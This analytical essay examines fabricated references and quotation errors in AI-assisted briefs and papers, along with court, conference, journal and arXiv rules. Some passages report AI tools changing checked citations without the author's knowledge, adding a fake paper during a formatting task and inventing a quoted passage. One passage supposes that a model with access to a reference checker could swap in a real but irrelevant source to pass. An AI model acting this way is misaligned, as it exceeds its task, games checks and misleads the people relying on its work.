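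The firm reviewed the documents again before filing but missed the changes. Yale law students found them while working on a brief for the other side. They reported that one quoted phrase didn't appear in the cited case and that no other court had ever written it. Gottlieb learned of the errors from that brief on the evening of 10 February, a month after filing his own, and reported them to the court the next day.

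The court found that seven errors resulted from negligence, according to Law360's *Conn. Justices Order Education For Atty Who Missed AI Flubs*. In August it ordered Gottlieb to take six hours of legal education, half of it on generative AI. He and his firm each had to donate $1,000 to an organisation that trains lawyers to use the technology.

By his own account, Gottlieb checked the citations before using ChatGPT, and the court also said that ChatGPT had made the changes without his knowledge. His first check may have been perfectly good. If a check removes a share c of the errors in a draft with error rate e, and later editing corrupts a share a of the citations, the final error rate is roughly e(1 − c) + a, which is still a when the check is perfect (c = 1).

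Something similar seems to have happened with the dental paper that cited a garbled version of Guillaume Cabanac's preprint. Its co-author Brett Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the references ChatGPT suggested had all been "independently reviewed and verified", yet the garbled one got in. Naddaf and Quill also warn that authors who use AI only to format a reference list may not realise that it has reworded titles or changed identifiers.

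People are likely to skip the last check when they ask for a shorter brief or a tidier reference list, because the task seems minor and doesn't feel like asking for new sources. But this kind of error is unusually easy to find if the author has kept the version they checked. Software can show every difference between the citations and quotations in the two versions, so the author has to recheck only the ones that changed.

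## What journals, courts and AI developers require, and what the baselines imply

Most of the rules in force in late 2026 punish references to works that don't exist. Several also forbid misreporting a real source, but journals and conferences rarely check for this, and courts check mainly when an opponent complains. An average literature review by a human author would comply with a ban on fabricated references but fail a fairly modest test of whether its sources support its claims.

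### arXiv's one-year suspension

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, explained the penalty in a thread that FlowingData (2026) reproduces. Authors are responsible for everything in a paper, including "incorrect references, or misleading content" that an AI tool produced, but arXiv suspends them only if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check the tool's output. An invented reference counts as such evidence, but a misreported source hardly ever does, because a person could have made the same mistake. Authors are therefore very unlikely to be suspended for misreporting a source.

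Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that Dietterich announced this on X and not on a formal arXiv page. Accounts of what follows the suspension differ. Tay writes that a peer-reviewed venue must accept any further paper before arXiv will take it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement applies "in a number of cases" and typically ends after three such papers. Co-authors who agreed to be listed normally share the blame. If a physics collaboration with thousands of members is involved, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration.

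Times Higher Education reported one reaction to arXiv's ban in its headline, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv papers from August 2025 contained 3,353 fabricated references. If each affected paper had three, arXiv would have to suspend authors over about 1,100 papers from that month.

### Conference rules

The big AI conferences have similar rules but different penalties. The table draws on the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, statements from ICLR (2026) and ACL, and the policy of EACL, ACL's European sister conference.

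| Conference | What breaks the rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Hallucinated citations | A violation of the code of conduct |
| ICLR 2026 | A hallucinated reference that human reviewers have confirmed | Rejection, with a right of appeal |
| ACL 2026 | A reference to nonexistent literature, whether a person or a model wrote it | Rejection, even after acceptance |
| EACL 2027 | Any unverifiable reference | Possible rejection, and possible exclusion of all the authors from the 2027 and 2028 conferences |

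NeurIPS had been milder. After GPTZero found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted in 2025, the board said that even if 1.1% of papers had wrong references because of AI, their content was "not necessarily invalidated" (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the entry. The board's argument is reasonable for a paper whose value lies in a proof or an experiment, but much less convincing for a literature review, where the references are most of the content.

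Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, rejects the board's position. She would treat a hallucinated reference like a hallucinated experimental result, regardless of how many there are or how sound the rest of the paper is, because authors cite earlier work as evidence. But many citations aren't evidence in that sense. One commenter on the post mentions health papers that cite a study of how common a disease is just to explain that diseases are bad.

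ICLR found that enforcing a strict rule still takes a lot of human work. Its software also flagged real papers, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at every flagged paper. The conference rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for breaking rules of any kind, so it rejected at most 4% for fake references.

ACL's organisers found nonexistent references in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. They rejected the papers and later decided that these had to go through the normal resubmission process. EACL's rule is harsher, and its looser wording could cover real works that are hard to verify, such as a dissertation or an article in a regional journal, although senior committee members check each flag. Sakai and colleagues found at least one fabricated reference in 3.7% of papers at a similar conference in 2025. At that rate,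 about one paper in 27 would put its authors at risk of a two-year exclusion under EACL's rule.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, written for the 2027 conference, has the broadest rule. It treats a "substantial falsehood" or "misrepresentation" produced by a model as an ethics violation, which would cover many major quotation errors. In 2026, however, ICLR enforced its policy on submissions largely by searching for references to nonexistent publications.

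### Journals and publishers

Journals' responses to fake references range from asking for clarification to rejecting the paper. Naddaf and Quill report that Springer Nature withdraws submissions in which it finds hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct, and Wiley may ask authors to clarify minor issues. Alison Johnston, the political science editor who rejected a quarter of one month's submissions, doesn't let the authors resubmit.

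More publishers are screening references before publication. Frontiers' software flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some of these are false alarms. IOP Publishing screens submissions to all the journals it owns.

Publishers do far less about papers already in print. According to The Decoder, 98.4% of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit had drawn no response from their publishers at the time of the audit, leaving about 45 that had. Editors may also lack a clear basis for acting. ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise* quotes 2025 guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors. The guidance recommends retraction when someone has compromised peer review or publication, and gives citation manipulation as an example. That term usually means adding real references to inflate someone's citation count,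 so it doesn't clearly cover invented ones.

Medical journals may be the main exception to the neglect of quotation errors. According to *ICMJE Updates 2025*, a summary by Enago, which sells services to authors, the 2025 recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) make authors responsible for accurate references. The summary adds that authors must, where necessary, attest that a reference is appropriate for the claim it supports. In January 2026, the committee added a section on AI and revised its guidance on misconduct (ICMJE, 2026).

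An attestation at least addresses the right problem, though it won't catch honest misreadings.

### Courts

UNC Law Library reports that in late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its court rules to require verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". The requirement that authorities exist is much like the rule New York adopted the same year. The requirement that they be accurately cited could cover anything from a typo to a misstated holding.

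If "accurately cited" covers typing slips, lawyers have long failed to meet this standard. The errors Liu and colleagues found in old appellate briefs suggest that at least 1.4% of citations had a wrong name, page or quotation. At that rate, if slips occur independently, about a quarter of briefs with 20 citations would contain one. Judges are unlikely to punish such slips, so the rule's effect will depend on how seriously they treat other citation errors.

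Federal judges can rely on Rule 11, which covers what lawyers vouch for when they sign a filing. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, lawyers on both sides had filed nonexistent or incorrect citations after using AI. Fox (2026) writes in *How To Avoid an AI Horror Story* that the judge treated this as a Rule 11 violation because the lawyers obviously hadn't read the nonexistent cases they cited. The judge disqualified and fined both sets of lawyers, ordered one of them to take a course on AI and sent the order to their state bars.

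Other penalties in 2025 and 2026 ranged from a few hours of legal education to losing the case. Penalties don't always fall on the person who made the mistake. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi court sanctioned a supervising lawyer for failing to catch a colleague's errors. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third, a local lawyer, said the filing had arrived at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

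Some judges now expect the opposing side to check citations too. The court in *Billups* told all parties to flag AI misuse diligently, and a Minnesota judge was unhappy that opposing lawyers had left the court as the "last line of defense". In a California dispute, apparently the one involving the invented *Twigg* case, the party who appealed forfeited the claim. Fox advises lawyers to check every citation in an opponent's briefs, including final replies, which they normally can't answer. That advice makes sense for the lawyers, but their clients will pay for work that someone else should have done.

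Courts punish misreported sources more readily than journals do. The *Billups* court objected to misrepresented case law as well as a fictitious citation, and the *LeTennier* judges discussed a real case that the lawyer had cited for the opposite of its holding. But in the best-known sanctions orders, misstatements mostly appear alongside invented cases, so a lawyer who only misrepresents real cases is probably much less likely to be sanctioned.

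### What developers promise

All these rules put responsibility on the person who submits or signs the work. NeurIPS bars models and agents from authorship for this reason. The company that built the tool owes the user only what it has promised, unless some other law applies.

LexisNexis used to promise "hallucination-free" linked citations, but this was true only of the links. A promise about citations is of limited use if it covers only whether the cited sources exist.

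GPTZero, which screens references for EACL, told Goldman that its tool is more than 99% accurate. But if the tool wrongly flagged 1% of real references, about 45% of papers with 60 real references would get at least one flag. It would be more useful to report separately the share of fake references the tool catches (recall) and the share of real references it wrongly flags (the false alarm rate). The equivalent for a research assistant would be to report what share of its references don't exist and what share of its cited claims the sources don't support.

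### Is it right to punish fabrication first?

Speed is a good reason to concentrate on fabricated references. Software can search for 60 titles in minutes, and people then have to examine only the titles it flags. To check whether the sources support the claims, someone has to read them, which would take about two weeks at Smith and Cumberledge's pace.

The evidence is also clearer, and a journal or conference needs proof that will survive an appeal if it wants to punish people. ICLR decided it would act on AI-written papers only when a senior reviewer had identified concrete evidence.

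Supporters also argue that a fake reference proves nobody checked it. Dietterich concludes that "we can't trust anything in the paper". This inference is reasonable but can fail. Jessica describes a friend who gave a model a complete and correct set of citations shortly before a deadline and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as one of its authors. This shows that the friend hadn't read the final reference list, but it isn't evidence that the friend hadn't read the real sources.

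The main argument against current practice is that journals screen out fabricated references but rarely look for major quotation errors, which are about 30 times as common. At Baethge and Jergas's rate, a medical paper with 60 references, each cited for one claim, would contain an average of about 4.8 major quotation errors. At Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025, 0.27% of references, the same paper would contain an average of 0.16 fabricated references.

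A rule against fabrication can also lead to errors that are harder to find. An author whose reference fails the check can replace it with a real paper on roughly the same topic, and so can a model that has access to the checker. The new reference will pass even if the paper doesn't support the claim. A commenter under Jessica's post would prefer a fake reference, because it wastes less time than a real paper that turns out to be irrelevant.

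A low fabrication rate is therefore weak evidence that a journal's papers, or a tool's answers, report their sources accurately. This is not a reason to tolerate fabricated references, since checking for them takes little effort.

### Three versions of one literature review

Each of the four views on AI research assistants implies a standard that a journal or a buyer could apply. To compare these standards, suppose three literature reviews each make 60 claims and cite a different source for each claim.

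| Review | Fabricated references | Major quotation errors | Minor quotation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person, with average error rates | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Written by an AI tool with search, unchecked | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Written by an AI tool and edited by a person | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The human numbers come from Baethge and Jergas's rates. The eight major errors match the 13.9% of WikiCrow's cited statements that their sources didn't support. The five minor errors beside them and all the numbers in the last row are invented for illustration. In the edited review, the author corrected most of the errors and then let a chatbot format the reference list, but the chatbot added a fake reference.

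### A ceiling at the human rate

Under the parity view, the tool could make each kind of error as often as people do. For major quotation errors, that rate is 8.0%, or 4.8 in 60. For fabricated scholarly references, the rough upper limit from the *Lancet* audit's 2023 figures is so low that in practice the tool could fabricate none.

A single review is too short to show whether a tool meets the 8.0% ceiling. If errors are independent, an author with exactly that error rate has a 53% chance of making five or more errors in 60 citations. To avoid failing more than 5% of such authors by chance, a review of that length would have to be allowed up to eight errors. The unchecked AI review would then pass, although its error rate is well above the human average. A tool with twice the human rate would pass about 36% of the time.

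The ceiling makes more sense as a test of the tool than of a single review. Over ten reviews, a tool at the human rate would make about 48 major errors and one at twice that rate would make about 96, which is too large a difference to be chance. Reading the 600 sources in those reviews would take 100 working days at Smith and Cumberledge's rate of six a day. The developer should pay for this, since it can spread the cost across all its users, but someone independent should do the reading.

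The edited review fails because of one fake reference, although it has far fewer errors than the human review. The standard sets a separate limit for each kind of error, so having fewer of one kind can't make up for having too many of another, though the result may seem unfair.

### No fabricated references after an automated check

This standard is close to what conferences already require. The human review and the unchecked AI review both pass, and the edited review fails until its author removes the fake citation. The unchecked review passes with eight major errors, just as it would with none.

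Authors could run the check before submitting, which would leave editors with fewer fakes to investigate. Topaz, quoted in a blog's repost of a report on the *Lancet* audit (Awesome Capital, 2026), says both authors and journals should double-check, while Bauchner and Rivara place the responsibility on authors. Editors would still have to confirm the result, because careless authors are the most likely to skip the check.

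False alarms would also affect some authors more than others. The tools that Badalova and Mayr tested would flag 17 to 45 of 60 sound references if they did as badly on this review as they did in testing. Someone who cites mainstream English-language journals would probably get far fewer false alarms. Historians and authors who cite regional journals in other languages would have to prove more often that their sources exist. A fair rule would accept a scan of the title page or a library record as proof.

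### A weighted score for support

The view that puts support first needs a score that counts serious errors more heavily. One simple version gives a fabricated reference or a major quotation error one point and a minor error 0.2. With F fabricated references, M major errors and m minor errors among N citations, the score per 100 citations is:

S = 100 × (F + M + 0.2m)/N

Suppose the limit is five points per 100 citations, or three points for this review. The human review, with six points, and the unchecked AI review, with nine, both fail. The edited review passes with 2.4 points, even though it includes a fabricated reference.

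The weights and the limit are matters of judgment. With these weights, the average human rates give about 9.6 points per 100 citations, so authors would have to cut their score nearly in half to meet a limit of five. The weights should also depend on what readers will do with the claim. In a review meant to guide prescribing, for example, omitting that the patients in the 1980 opioid letter were in hospital should count for at least a full point. The same reasoning could justify failing any review that bases its main conclusion on a fabricated reference.

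This standard measures the harm to the reader better than the others, but it takes the most work to apply. Using AI judges would take much less work than two weeks of a person's time, but the ones that Leung, Lumer and colleagues tested rejected 18% to 47% of sound citations. At those rates, they would wrongly reject 11 to 28 citations in a review of this length whose citations were all sound.

### A record of checking

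Under the checking view, the requirement would be evidence that someone checked the citations, rather than an error rate. For each citation, a useful record would give the supporting passage, its page number and the name of the person who read it. The author would then compare the final text with the version they had checked.

The unchecked AI review fails because it has no record. The human review also fails unless its author kept notes. In the edited review, 59 of the 60 citations could have entries in the record. The other cites a paper that doesn't exist, so there is no passage to copy. A model could also invent a passage, as ChatGPT did in *Mata v. Avianca*, so whoever reads the record should open a few of the sources.

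Authors would do most of the work of compiling the record. At ten minutes per citation, it would take ten hours, or less if the author took notes while reading. Editors and readers would save time because they could go straight to the right page. But a complete record can still contain misreadings. If the author misunderstood five sources, the record would include five passages that don't support the claims they are cited for, and someone else would have to notice the mismatch.

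ICLR's policy for 2027 comes fairly close to this. In its template, ICLR asks authors to say how they reviewed AI-assisted work. However, it requires them to disclose AI use only for certain tasks, such as developing hypotheses or interpreting results. It recommends, but does not require, disclosure for finding literature, summarising it and formatting references, which are the tasks most likely to produce citation errors.

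The results for the three reviews are:

| Standard | Written by a person | AI, unchecked | AI, edited by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate for each error | Passes | Passes alone, but the tool fails if this is typical | Fails |
| No fabricated references | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Weighted support | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Record of checking | Fails without notes | Fails | Fails on one citation |

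The edited review has the fewest errors but passes only one of the four tests. It would pass all four if its author deleted the fake reference and the claim that depends on it, provided the record covers the other 59 citations. This is a good argument for letting authors correct an isolated fake before publication. A year's suspension makes more sense for repeated or widespread fabrication.

### When one tool has many users

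A tool that matches the human error rate might still do more damage than people do, because it can repeat the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 reviews cite the same paper, and each has an 8% chance of misreporting it. If the reviewers work independently, about 80 reviews will be wrong, and a reader who compares several will probably notice the conflict. If all the reviewers rely on a tool that always reads the paper the same way, there is an 8% chance that every review is wrong. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but comparing reviews won't reveal the tool's errors.

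This seems to be a smaller problem for fabricated references, since GPT-5 rarely gave the same one twice in *GhostCite*. Repeated misreadings are more plausible because every user's model may work from the same abstract or search excerpt, but there seems to be no good measurement of how often they happen. Many people can also make the same mistake, as happened in the reviews that cited Stang's commentary.

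Scale also has an advantage, because a developer can correct a fault for every future user, while nobody can retrain thousands of scholars at once, though papers already in print would still be wrong. On balance, a widely used tool should probably be held to a lower error rate than an individual author, and testers should ask it about the same source in several ways to see whether it repeats a mistake.

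Even without repetition, the total number of errors depends on how much people write. If a tool halves the error rate but people write three times as many reviews, the total rises by half.

### Human work that fails the same test

A standard that the average human author would fail is hard to defend if it applies only to AI. A journal that applied the weighted score only to AI-assisted work would fail an AI-assisted review with four major errors but publish a human-written review with five. Authors would also have a reason to hide their use of AI.

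ACL avoids this problem by applying its rule whether a person or an AI wrote the reference. The same rule would have caught the phantom Van der Geer article, which got into hundreds of papers without AI. Extending the principle to quotation errors would be much more disruptive, because authors with average error rates would hardly ever write a whole review without a major error.

A journal could begin with a limit near the human average, about 9.6 points per 100 citations, and lower it as authors and tools improve. Many human reviews would still fail at first, and the journal would have to pay people to identify them. It could reduce that cost by requiring authors to give a page number and the supporting passage for each important claim, so that a reviewer could check ten claims in an afternoon.
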